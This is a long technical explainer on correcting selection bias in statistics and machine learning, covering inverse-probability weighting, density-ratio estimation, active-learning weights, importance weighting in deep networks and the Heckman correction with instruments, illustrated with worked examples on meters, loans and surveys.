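An expected number can partly replace an exact count. Suppose the company has no record of rejected proposals, but knows from similar firms that airport shops should have come up about five times, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events. The chance of no approvals is e^(−0.8 × 5) if the shops are profitable and e^(−0.1 × 5) if they lose money. Seeing no approvals is therefore e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely if the shops lose money. This is much weaker evidence than the ratio of 1,800 from an exact count, partly because there may have been no proposals. It also assumes that people are equally likely to propose profitable and loss-making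 shops. If staff don't propose what they expect the committee to reject, that is another selection rule the developer would have to include.

This is another reason to keep a count of the cases considered, and preferably their inputs. A hospital that records every patient who arrives can learn something from the patients its doctors chose not to X-ray. A web crawl that stores only the pages that passed its filter provides no such evidence about the pages it rejected.

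### Putting the selection rule inside a simulator

The likelihood can be very hard to compute. In an epidemic, for example, one person's infection affects another's, so the unseen term requires a sum over all the ways the disease could have spread. A developer who can simulate the process can avoid this calculation. For Wald's planes, a program would pick a value of q and a pattern of hits, simulate 400 planes, remove those that are shot down and record the hits on the rest. It would repeat this many times with different values. The plausible values of q are those whose runs produce records like the real ones.

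Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, train a neural network to infer unknown quantities from data filtered by a known selection rule. A simulator draws these quantities from a prior, generates a whole population and then applies the rule. The network receives only the selected data and learns to return a probability distribution for the unknown quantities. It can then analyse a real dataset in seconds, and similar ones without further training.

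They first applied the network to a study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich. The participants were not representative of the city, and the test results became less complete over five rounds. On 1,000 simulated versions of the study, the network's estimates were more accurate than either the raw share of positives or a weighted share that used only people with results. When no results were missing, the network and the weighting agreed. On the real data, the network estimated that 5.96% of people had antibodies in the third round and 11.73% in the fifth, while weighting gave 6.70% and 11.19%. Nobody knows the true figures for the real study, so the simulations are better evidence of the network's accuracy.

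Another application used the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town. If someone develops dementia after their last examination and then dies, the study may never record the dementia. Arruda and colleagues trained one network on simulated histories that followed this recording rule and another on complete simulated histories. Only the first network recovered the true rates of dementia and death from simulated data with the same gaps.

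The third study recruited households in which a child had tested positive for the coronavirus. This rule makes children more likely to be the first person infected in the recorded households, even if they aren't more likely to be in the wider population. A conventional method that computed the likelihood as if households had entered at random took over 12 hours on 96 processors and misestimated several features of how the virus spreads. The trained network took seconds and recovered the true values in simulations. When households entered at random, both methods were accurate, so the conventional method's errors came from assuming the wrong selection rule.

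Arruda and colleagues also check the rule. They train a classifier on pairs of parameters and data to tell whether each pair came straight from the simulator or has parameters inferred by the network. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart. On the real Framingham data, it scored about 0.65 for the network that included the rule, which was not a statistically significant difference from 0.5, and close to 1 for the network without it.

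The check can expose a selection rule that predicts the wrong kind of data, as it did here, but not one that predicts the right data for the wrong reason. For the town with 750 residents, a simulator built on either testing rule could pass, since both rules reproduced every recorded number. Arruda and colleagues' claim that a wrong selection rule "does not remain silent" is therefore too strong. They also acknowledge that the classifier works on a summary of the data and may miss differences that the summary leaves out.

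The simulator doesn't need an exact rule. If the developer knows the rule's form but not its selection probabilities, the program can draw those from a prior too, and the answer will reflect the uncertainty about them. But where the data cannot determine the probabilities, the answer will depend on the prior. Other ways to learn a rule include Heckman's model, which estimates selection and outcome together, and a random audit, which collects outcomes for some cases chosen at random. According to the abstract of a talk at MLconf, a machine-learning conference, even a small randomly collected subset can greatly improve the correction for the rest of the data.

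### Learning from which ratings exist

The record of which outcomes are missing sometimes contains far more data than the outcomes themselves. Suppose a film service has 1,000 viewers and 1,000 films, and the viewers have rated 2% of the million possible viewer-film pairs. Filling in the missing ratings is called matrix completion. A method that uses only the ratings has 20,000 numbers, but the service also knows whether a rating exists for each of the million pairs.

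Jedra and colleagues (2023) use this second table to help complete the first. They assume that the same hidden tastes affect both which films people watch and how they rate them, so two viewers who have rated many of the same films are likely to have similar tastes, even if neither has rated the film in question. An algorithm can use the complete yes-or-no table to find similar viewers and similar films, and then predict a missing rating from those viewers' ratings of those films. The developer needs to know that choices and ratings have common causes, but doesn't need to know each selection probability in advance.

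If people choose films for reasons unrelated to how much they enjoy them, such as what a partner wants to watch, the pattern of their choices will group viewers by the wrong characteristics. The developer also has to know which films each viewer could have watched. A viewer who has rated no horror films may dislike horror or live in a country where the service doesn't offer it.

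## Reweighting when selection depends on recorded variables

If selection depends only on recorded variables, the selected cases of each kind are a fair sample of all cases of that kind. The data are then wrong only in their proportions, because some kinds were more likely to be selected than others. A developer can correct the proportions by giving each case an importance weight. To do this, the developer must know or estimate the selection probabilities, but doesn't need to infer anything from the absence of a case.

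### Dividing by the selection probability

An electricity company has 500 urban meters, of which 10% are faulty, and 500 rural meters, of which 30% are faulty, so the true rate is 20%. Its inspectors check each urban meter with probability 0.8 and each rural meter with probability 0.1. If the numbers come out exactly as expected, the records look like this:

| Area | Meters | Inspected | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
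|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Rural | 500 | 50 | 15 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 150 |

The raw fault rate is 55 / 450, or 12.2%. But each inspected rural meter represents ten rural meters, while each inspected urban meter represents 1.25 urban ones. Weighting each inspected meter by the number it represents gives 200 faults in 1,000 meters, which is the correct rate of 20%.

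This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952. Let S_i, y_i and π_i be the values of S, the outcome and the selection probability for case i. Then

estimated total = Σ_i S_i y_i / π_i

Over repeated samples, S_i averages π_i, so each term averages π_i y_i / π_i = y_i, and the sum averages the true total. This cancellation requires positivity, meaning that π_i is greater than zero for every case. If π_i is zero, case i never enters the sample, and its term contributes zero instead of y_i.

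Suppose the inspectors never check rural meters. The estimate is then 50 faults in 1,000 meters, or 5%, because it misses all 150 rural faults. Dividing by the total weight of the inspected meters (500) instead of by 1,000 gives 10%, which is the urban rate. No other choice of weights helps, because weights apply only to meters that were inspected, and the inspection records would be the same whether every rural meter worked or every one was broken.

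### The weighted training loss

The same idea works for training a model, with the loss on each case in place of y. Let the weight be w(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x). The average weighted loss over the selected cases is

E[w(x) × loss | S=1] = Σ loss(x, y) × P(x, y) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

where the sum runs over all x and y for which P(S=1 | x) is above zero. If selection depends only on recorded variables, the final fraction is 1. If positivity also holds, the sum covers the whole target population, so the right-hand side is the average loss the developer wants to minimise. Zadrozny proved this for any classifier and any loss function. When selection also depends on hidden causes of the outcome, the fraction differs from 1 and these weights leave a bias behind.

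She checked the result on a charity's donation records, where the average gift was 15.62. She kept donors in the lower four income bands with probability 0.3 and those in the upper four with probability 0.9, and repeated this 1,000 times. The raw averages were consistently too high because richer donors gave more. The weighted averages were centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more.

A developer can either multiply each case's loss by its weight or resample the cases so that their frequencies match the weights. For resampling, Zadrozny recommends rejection sampling, which keeps each case with a probability proportional to its weight. In the meter example, the developer would keep all 50 rural records and each urban record with probability 1.25 / 10, which leaves about 50 of the 400 urban records. This sample has the right proportions, but most of the urban data has been discarded.

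### What unequal weights cost

Weighting also loses information, because the estimate now depends heavily on a few cases. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the meters this is 1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 50 × 10²), or about 178, although the inspectors checked 450. A random sample of 178 meters would have a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for a random sample of 450. This increase is reasonable to accept because reweighting removes an error of 7.8 points.

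The variance of the weighted estimate rises steeply as selection probabilities approach zero. If the inspectors checked rural meters with probability 0.002, they would expect to check just one, with a weight of 500. The effective sample size would be about 4, and the estimated fault rate would be about 5% if that meter worked and 55% if it was faulty. Positivity holds here, but the estimate is too imprecise to be much use.

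Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in an input with no effect on the outcome still changes the weights, and can make the weighted loss noisier even if the developer knows the weights exactly. In the earlier example, each of 100 inputs is 0.3 standard deviations higher in the target population. Weighting for all of them divides the effective sample size by e^(100 × 0.09), or about 8,100, which reduces 10,000 training cases to an effective sample of about one. If only two of the inputs affect the outcome, the developer can weight for those two and keep an effective sample of about 8,350.

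However, the effective sample size does not depend on outcomes, and unequal selection can make an estimate more precise. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that if each case's chance of selection is proportional to the model's loss on it, the weighted estimate exactly equals the average loss over all the available cases. A case with twice the loss then has half the weight, so loss times weight is the same for every case. Nobody can sample this way, because it requires knowing the losses in advance, but the result explains why survey designers sample more heavily where they expect large values.

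### Weights known by design

Reweighting is simplest when a survey plan fixes each case's chance of inclusion before anyone collects data. Each case is then weighted by the inverse of that chance. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, extend this to several samples, each with its own known selection rule. The samples must together cover the population and overlap enough to link them all, but no single sample has to cover it alone.

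Suppose one survey covers only cities and suburbs, and another covers only suburbs and the countryside. If the first contains two city households for every suburban one, and the second contains three rural households for every suburban one, the ratio of city to suburban to rural households in the population must be 2 : 1 : 3. If neither survey covered the suburbs, the ratio of city to rural households would be unknown, because the surveys would have no group in common. Laforgue and Clémençon find such ratios in general by solving a system of equations, and prove that a model trained on the combined, reweighted data improves with sample size at the same rate as one trained on unbiased data.

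Selection probabilities can also be known when a program chooses the cases. In active learning, a program has a pool of N unlabelled cases and repeatedly chooses one for a person to label, usually one that it expects to be informative. The choices depend on earlier ones and nobody labels the same case twice, so simply dividing by the probability of each choice gives a biased estimate. Farquhar and colleagues derive a weight that works. If the program labels M cases in all and chose the m-th with probability q, that case's weight is

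1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

Since N − m + 1 cases were still unlabelled at that point, (N − m + 1) q is the ratio of the choice's probability to its probability under random selection. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first case chosen with twice the random probability has a weight of 0.55, and one chosen with half the random probability has a weight of 1.90. If every choice is random, or if the program labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1.

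Many active learning programs always choose the case with the highest score, which gives all the others a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest occasionally choosing a case at random, or turning the scores into selection probabilities. Either change restores positivity. Without either change, the estimated loss omits the contribution of cases the program could never choose, just as the estimate for the meters omitted the rural faults.

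A labelling policy can also set the probabilities to get the most information from a budget. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, rank language models by asking people which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. For each prompt and pair of models, their policy sets the probability of buying a human judgement as

√(information / (λ × cost))

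Here "information" is higher if people are likely to disagree and if their preference would strongly affect the ranking. The number λ keeps spending within the budget. A comparison that costs four times as much is half as likely to be bought. The user also sets a minimum probability for the policy so that positivity always holds. The estimator combines the resulting weights with a model that predicts the preferences.

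In simulations with the same budget, this policy had a lower average error than random labelling for all three types of ranking score that Frauen and colleagues tried, but the differences were small and the 95% intervals overlapped. A stronger reason to use such a policy is that it gives the developer a record of every selection probability.

### Weights estimated from data

Without such a record, the developer has to estimate the weights by comparing the training inputs with inputs from the target population. One method is to use the classifier described earlier. Another is to estimate the density of inputs in each sample and divide the target density by the training density, but a small error in the training density can produce a large error in the ratio.

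Least-squares importance fitting avoids the division by fitting the ratio directly. Let w(x) be the true ratio and ŵ(x) the estimate. The squared error of the estimate is

½ E_train[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_train[ŵ(x)²] − E_target[ŵ(x)] + constant

The right-hand side does not contain the true ratio, because the average of ŵ(x) w(x) over the training inputs equals the average of ŵ(x) over the target inputs. The developer can calculate both remaining averages from the two samples and choose the ŵ that minimizes the right-hand side.

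Kernel mean matching, which Huang, Smola and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, also avoids estimating the densities. It chooses weights so that the weighted averages of certain features in the training data match their averages in the target sample. If the only feature is "urban", 89% of inspected meters have it, compared with 50% of all meters. The method would therefore give each rural meter eight times the weight of an urban one. In practice it uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that implicitly represents a very large set of features. With a suitable kernel, two distributions must be identical if all these features have the same averages in both.

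A third method groups similar cases into clusters and uses the share of each cluster that entered the data as the selection probability. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, worked out how much errors in the estimated weights can harm the model. They studied learning methods for which a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss on any case, including support vector regression and other kernel methods that penalise complicated functions. For weights based on the frequency of each distinct input, the loss under estimated weights differs from the loss under perfect weights by at most

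C × B² × √((ln(2m′) + ln(1/δ)) / (p₀n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. B is the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated, and m′ is the number of distinct training inputs. The term p₀n is roughly the number of times the rarest training input occurs in the full dataset of n cases. C depends on the loss and the kernel, and is smaller if the penalty on complicated functions is stronger.

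This bound grows with the square of B and shrinks with the square root of p₀n, so halving the lowest selection probability could require 16 times as many cases of the rarest kind to keep the same guarantee. The bound for kernel mean matching grows only in proportion to the largest weight, but it also contains a factor that becomes very large when some training inputs are nearly identical.

Cortes and colleagues then compared the methods on nine regression datasets. They simulated a selection rule that depended only on the inputs, and used the leaves of a decision tree as clusters. Four of the results were:

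| Dataset | No weights | True weights | Clustering | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| California housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| CPU-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| Puma8nh | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

The figures are mean squared errors relative to the variance of the outcome, so a model that always predicted the mean would score about 1. Clustering had a lower error than no weights on all nine datasets, but kernel mean matching had a higher error on four. The comparison probably overstates the usual benefit of weighting, because for each dataset Cortes and colleagues chose the one of ten selection rules for which true weights helped most. They also knew of no principled way to tune kernel mean matching by cross-validation, since it can't produce weights for held-out cases.

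All these methods work less well when there are many inputs. Jiao and colleagues first train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the outcome, then estimate the weights from those features alone. For a function of a given smoothness, their upper bound on the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/4) with two features but only like n^(−1/102) with 100 raw inputs. With 16 times as much data, the first bound would halve and the second would fall by about 3%. The approach requires the features to retain all the information in the inputs that is relevant to the outcome. If the network drops something that matters only for cases that are rare in the training data, reweighting can't restore it.

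### Job changers in Japan

Official statistics offer a practical test because researchers can eventually check their estimates against the correct figure. The Japanese government publishes the share of job changers whose wages rose by more than 10% after a delay of 6 to 13 months. In *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, Takada and Izumi (2025) used records from the country's largest private employment agency to try to estimate this share within days.

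The agency's records cover less than 5% of job changers and are far from representative. In the second half of 2018, the average age of job changers was about 31 in the agency's data and about 40 in the government survey. About 79% had a university degree in the agency's data, compared with 35% in the survey. Takada and Izumi used least-squares importance fitting to weight the agency's records by characteristics such as age, education and the size of the previous employer. The survey for the current period would not yet be available, so they built the target sample from year-old survey responses and a forecast of how many people would change jobs through each channel.

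Takada and Izumi compared the estimates with the official figures for 11 half-years. The benchmark, which was the latest available official percentage scaled by the change in the agency's own figure since then, had an average error of 2.55. Weighting reduced this to 1.82, and training a random forest on the weighted records reduced it to 1.60. Of the 12 combinations of learning method and weights they tried, six were significantly better than the benchmark at the 5% level.

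Takada and Izumi also multiplied the weighted estimates by a constant, because they judged that the recorded characteristics did not fully explain who used the agency. They calculated the constant from past differences between their estimates and the official figures. All the reported results for the weighted estimates include it, so we cannot tell from them how well the weights would have done alone. The method also needs the official survey to continue, because both the target sample and the constant come from it.

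### Which learners need weights

A developer estimating an average, such as a fault rate, needs to account for selection whenever it is related to the outcome, but training a model doesn't always require this. A model with a separate fault rate for each area will estimate 10% for urban meters and 30% for rural ones, with or without weights. A model with a single rate for all meters will estimate 12.2% without weights and 20% with them. The single-rate model can't fit both areas, so the weights determine which one it fits better.

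Zadrozny distinguishes local learners, whose output with unlimited data depends only on P(y | x), from global learners, whose output also depends on how common each x is. When selection depends only on x, it leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so it affects only the global learners. She classifies the main methods as follows:

| Learner | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | Models P(y given x) directly |
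| Hard-margin support vector machine | Local | Must classify every training case correctly, however common each kind is |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | Global | Trades errors on some cases against errors on others |
| Naive Bayes | Global | Treats inputs as independent given the outcome, which selection can make less accurate |
| Decision tree | Global | Chooses splits one variable at a time |

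In her experiment, which over-represented people under 30, the soft-margin machine's error fell as the training set grew, but the gap in error between biased and unbiased samples remained. Decision trees did very well, contrary to her theory. She suggests this is because selection affects where a tree splits but not the class estimates in its final groups.

Her classification of logistic regression holds only if the true probabilities follow a logistic curve in the inputs the model uses. A logistic regression without a term for area would estimate 12.2% for every meter. Shimodaira (2000) showed that if the model class contains the true relationship, ordinary unweighted fitting is the most efficient choice in large samples, and weights only add noise. Otherwise, weights move the model towards the best fit for the target population.

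### Why weights can lose their effect in deep networks

Large neural networks can usually fit every training case, so there is no trade-off between cases for the weights to settle. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but almost none after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weighting but different random starting points.

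The usual loss for classification explains much of this. Let z be the network's score for the correct class, which is positive when the network is right. For large z, the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight of w makes it

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 10, or 2.3. Once the network classifies every training case correctly, further training keeps raising the scores, and a shift of 2.3 becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a straight boundary can separate the data, training converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest cases on either side. The weights do not change this boundary, because giving a case a weight of 10 is like including it ten times, and the extra copies leave the boundary where it was.

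The formula also suggests why some remedies work. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect. The penalty discourages large coefficients, which stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and did not restore the effect. Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the influence of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. But the size of the effect depends on the penalty or the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to set either to produce the intended correction.

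Removing cases worked better than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton trained a network on fewer images of one animal, its predictions shifted towards the other animal, and weights did not reverse the shift. They suggest subsampling as an alternative to weights when the training set is large enough. The rejection sampling that Zadrozny recommends would subsample the data in this way.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/z, where z is the score. A weight of 10 then makes the loss 10/z, which is the same as dividing the score by 10, so the weight still has an effect however large the score becomes. In experiments with images, classifiers trained with their loss were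 up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual weighted loss.

The best weights for this loss may not be the inverse selection probabilities. In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, with far more inputs than cases, their guarantee requires weights close to the cube of the imbalance. If one class is ten times as common as the other in training but the two are equally common in use, the rarer class needs a weight of about 1,000. Inverse-probability weights give an unbiased estimate of the loss for a fixed model, but minimising the weighted loss is not guaranteed to produce the best model.

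Farquhar and colleagues found another example of this in active learning. Their weights improved linear regression, but neural networks trained on small sets of images performed about the same or slightly worse with them, even though the weighted estimates of the loss were unbiased and no noisier. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel when the weights aren't used. A network that overfits has a lower loss on its training cases than on new ones, while active learning selects unusually hard cases, which raises the training loss. The weights remove only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first.

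### Clipping, stabilising or leaving the weights out

If a few cases dominate the estimate, the developer can clip the weights by setting a maximum. If the company limits the rural weight to 5, the estimated fault rate falls from 20% to 16.7%, and the effective sample size rises from 178 to 300. The estimate is now less noisy but biased towards the raw rate, and a lower limit would reduce the noise and increase the bias further. Frauen and colleagues also mention trimming, which drops the kinds of case that were very unlikely to be selected. Trimming changes the target population, so the developer should report which cases the result no longer covers.

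Stabilising removes some of the noise from the number of cases selected. Suppose that by chance the inspectors check only 40 rural meters and find 12 faults. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate becomes (50 + 120) / 1,000, or 17%. The stabilised estimate, which divides by the actual total of the weights, 900, is 18.9%. The company can bring the estimate back to 20% by replacing the planned probability of 0.1 with the share of rural meters actually checked, 40 / 500. Estimated probabilities can therefore work better than the true ones if the groups are large enough. This may be one reason why clustering had a lower error than the true weights on two of Cortes and colleagues' nine datasets, although those differences could also be due to chance.

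Training without the weights is often best when the model is flexible enough to fit every part of the target population and the data cover each part reasonably well. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using their weights for evaluation, even where they advise against them for training, because overfitting no longer interferes once the model is fixed.

If it is unclear whether to reweight, the developer can train the model with and without the weights. When the model class is adequate and selection depends only on the recorded inputs, the two versions should approach the same predictions as the data grow. A difference too large to be noise therefore suggests that the model is too simple or that the assumption about selection is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model and the assumption are sound, because both versions learn from the same selected outcomes. If the inspectors had mostly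 visited rural meters that customers had complained about, without recording the complaints, both versions would overstate the rural fault rate by the same amount.

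## Modelling selection that depends on unrecorded causes

Weights cannot correct for unrecorded causes of selection, such as the complaints about rural meters. Economists have a similar problem with wages, which they observe only for people who work. Unrecorded causes such as ambition may affect both whether people work and how much they could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed treating the bias as a missing variable that an analyst can estimate and add to the wage equation. His method, the Heckman correction, uses one equation for selection and another for the outcome, and estimates how strongly the unrecorded causes in the two equations are related.

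### Two equations with correlated errors

Suppose a bank wants to predict the profit on a loan, in thousands of dollars, from an applicant's recorded details. Loan officers also meet the applicants, and their impressions affect the decision but never reach the file. The bank learns the profit only on the loans it approves. Heckman's model for this is

approved if g(w) + u > 0

profit = f(x) + ε

Here f(x) is the average profit over all applicants with inputs x, which the bank wants to know. The score g(w) depends on the recorded variables w that affect approval. The error u stands for everything unrecorded that affects approval, and ε for everything unrecorded that affects profit. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. If the officers can recognise applicants who will be more profitable than their files suggest, ρ is positive.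 If ρ is zero, the outcomes are missing at random and the bank can use the weights described earlier.

The size of the bias follows from two facts about normal variables. The average of ε among applicants with a given u is ρσu, so the average of ε among approved applicants is ρσ times their average u. Approved applicants are those with u above −g, and the average of a standard normal variable above −g is

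λ(g) = φ(g) / Φ(g)

where φ(g) is the height of the standard normal curve at g and Φ(g) is the area under it to the left of g. This ratio is the inverse Mills ratio. Since Φ(g) is also the probability of approval, the average profit on approved loans is

E[y | x, w, S=1] = f(x) + ρσλ(g)

The last term is the earlier covariance formula for selection bias, with ρσφ(g) as the covariance and Φ(g) as the selection probability. For a correlation of 0.9 and a noise scale σ of 0.5, it gives:

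| Share approved | g | Inverse Mills ratio | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 20% | −0.84 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| 5% | −1.64 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The bias is largest where the bank approves few applicants, because only those who made an unusually good impression get a loan.

### Fitting the model

The original procedure has two steps. The bank first fits a probit model to all applicants, with the probability of approval set to Φ(g(w)). This requires the recorded details of rejected applicants, but not their outcomes. The bank then calculates λ for each approved loan and regresses the profits of these loans on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To predict the profit for a new applicant, the bank uses f(x) without the λ term, because that term describes only approved loans.

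The usual formula for standard errors doesn't apply in the second step. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, a review of the method's use in criminology, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) found that this formula gave standard errors 10% to 30% too small. Standard statistical software corrects the standard errors automatically.

The alternative is to fit both equations at once by maximising the likelihood given earlier for seen and unseen cases. In Heckman's model, an unseen case contributes Φ(−g), and the probability that a case with outcome y enters the data is

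s(w, y) = Φ((g + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²))

where e = (y − f(x)) / σ is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome exceeds the average for those inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, this describes very perceptive loan officers. Among applicants with a 20% chance of approval overall, those whose loans would earn exactly the average profit have only a 3% chance, while those whose loans would earn 0.5 more have a 55% chance.

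Joint fitting is more precise than two-step fitting when the assumptions hold, but it was once expensive. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) reports that in 1976 the two-step solution cost $15 in computing time and the joint one $700. Joint fitting can also give different answers from different starting values. When Toomet and Henningsen refitted a textbook model of women's wages from other starting values, they found a solution with a higher likelihood than the published one.

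### Why weights fail and an instrument helps

Suppose the bank assigns applicants at random to a lenient officer, who approves 80%, or a strict one, who approves 20%. All the applicants have the same recorded inputs, and their true average profit is 1.00. By the figures above, the average profit is 1.16 on the lenient officer's loans and 1.63 on the strict officer's.

The average over all approved loans is 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 1.63, or 1.25. Inverse-probability weights give the two officers' loans equal total weight, which raises the average to 1.39. Weighting increases the error because it gives more influence to the strict officer's loans, which are more heavily selected. Other weights would not solve the problem, since no weighted average of 1.16 and 1.63 can equal 1.00.

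The officer's identity can solve it, because the officer affects approval but not how profitable an applicant would be. This makes it an instrument. The two averages give two equations:

1.16 = f + 0.35 × ρσ

1.63 = f + 1.40 × ρσ

Subtracting the first from the second gives ρσ = 0.47 / 1.05 ≈ 0.45, so f = 1.00. With only the strict officer's average, the bank could not tell whether f was 1.00 with hidden selection or 1.63 without it.

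The correction works only if the officer has no direct effect on profit. If the strict officer also charged higher interest, part of the 0.47 difference would come from the interest rate, and the correction would subtract too much.

### Relying on the shape of the curve

The model can sometimes be fitted without an instrument if f is a straight line, because λ is a curve. Any bend in the average outcomes then counts as evidence of selection. But λ is close to a straight line over most of its range. If g is spread evenly over the scores that give approval rates from 20% to 80%, the correlation between λ and g is about −0.997. This near-perfect correlation, known as collinearity, prevents the regression from separating their effects precisely.

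Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases with a true correlation of −0.7 between the errors. With an instrument, the estimated correlation was −0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. Without one, the estimate was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.73, which is too imprecise to rule out almost any value in the possible range of −1 to 1. When they widened the range of the single input tenfold, still without an instrument, the standard error fell to 0.09. Nearly every case at the top of the wider range was selected, so there was almost no bias there, and the assumption of a straight line allowed them to extrapolate from those cases to the rest of the range.

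A neural network usually can't use this information, because it can learn the biased curve f(x) + ρσλ(g(x)) as easily as f(x) itself. Without an instrument, only the assumed shape of the noise distinguishes the two.

### Instruments in machine learning data

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, lists several records that could serve as instruments in machine learning. Each of them can fail if it is related to the outcome in some other way:

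| Possible instrument | How it affects selection | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Some annotators skip more cases than others | Annotators also label the same case differently |
| Site | Some hospitals order more tests | Their patients differ in unrecorded ways |
| Sensor | Some sensors miss more events | Some sensors also read too high |
| Batch | The collection target changed between batches | The population changed too |
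| Deliberate randomness | A program sometimes ignores its usual selection rule | The developer did not record when this happened |

Deliberate randomness is the most reliable of these, because the developer knows the random choice is unrelated to the outcome. Active learning programs provide it when they occasionally choose a case at random. Howe also suggests using random assignment in successive halving, a tuning method that trains a model briefly under many settings and continues only with the most promising.

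Survey researchers sometimes use the interviewer's characteristics to model who responds. Dolgikh and Potanin (2026), in *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model*, give the example of a survey of food spending, where the interviewer's age, education and gender may affect whether a household answers but are plausibly unrelated to what it spends.

An instrument must also have a substantial effect on selection. If the lenient officer approved 21% of applicants and the strict one 20%, the two inverse Mills ratios would differ by only about 0.03. A chance difference of 0.03 between the officers' average profits would then change the estimate of ρσ by about 1, more than twice its true value.

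### Intervals that miss the outcomes

Hidden selection makes a model's uncertainty estimates wrong as well as its predictions. Many developers measure uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. They treat disagreement between the networks as a sign that the training data contain little information about a case, and add an estimate of the noise in the outcomes to get the total uncertainty.

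Under hidden selection, all the networks learn the same biased average, so their predictions tend to agree. The selected outcomes also vary less than outcomes in general, because the selection rule removes most of the low ones. In the bank example, where 20% of applicants get a loan, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.50 to 0.30 among approved loans. A model that fitted those loans perfectly would give 90% intervals of about ±0.50 around an average that is 0.63 too high. These intervals would contain the profit for only about 38% of all such applicants, however many loans or networks were used.

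Howe tested this in a simulation. The single input x ranged from −3 to 3, the true curve was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The selection probability fell from about 95% at low x to about 5% at high x, and also depended on a random instrument and on an unrecorded error. Each run began with 2,000 cases, of which about half were selected, and Howe made eight runs for each setting. The outcomes that matter here are those in the "selected-against" region, where the selection probability was 30% or less. The table gives the share of new outcomes that fell inside nominal 90% intervals when the correlation between the errors was 0.9:

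| Method | Instrument | Coverage | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Present | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble weighted by exact selection probabilities | Present | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction | Present | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Two-step correction | Absent | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint fit | Absent | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The weighted ensemble did worse than the unweighted one for the same reason as in the bank's example, even though Howe supplied the true probabilities. When the correlation was zero, the ordinary methods did not have this problem, although the data in the region were just as sparse. To check that the correction caused the improvement, Howe also trained a model with both equations but with the correlation fixed at zero, and it covered only 69.3% of outcomes.

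Without an instrument, the two-step correction's coverage was 40.3%, a small improvement on the deep ensemble's 28.8%, but its mean error was 0.778, so it had removed little of the bias. The deep ensemble's coverage was much higher with an instrument, at 64.4%, even though the method made no use of it, because the instrument admitted some cases for reasons unrelated to their outcomes, which diluted the bias. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives an uncorrected bias of 0.52 when 30% of cases are selected and 0.93 when 5% are.

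### Why the joint fit's coverage misleads

The joint fit without an instrument still gave a mean that was 0.582 too high, but its intervals covered 84.7% of outcomes, close to the nominal 90%. The data did not determine the correlation, so the five networks in the ensemble produced different estimates of it. These differences widened the intervals enough to include most of the outcomes.

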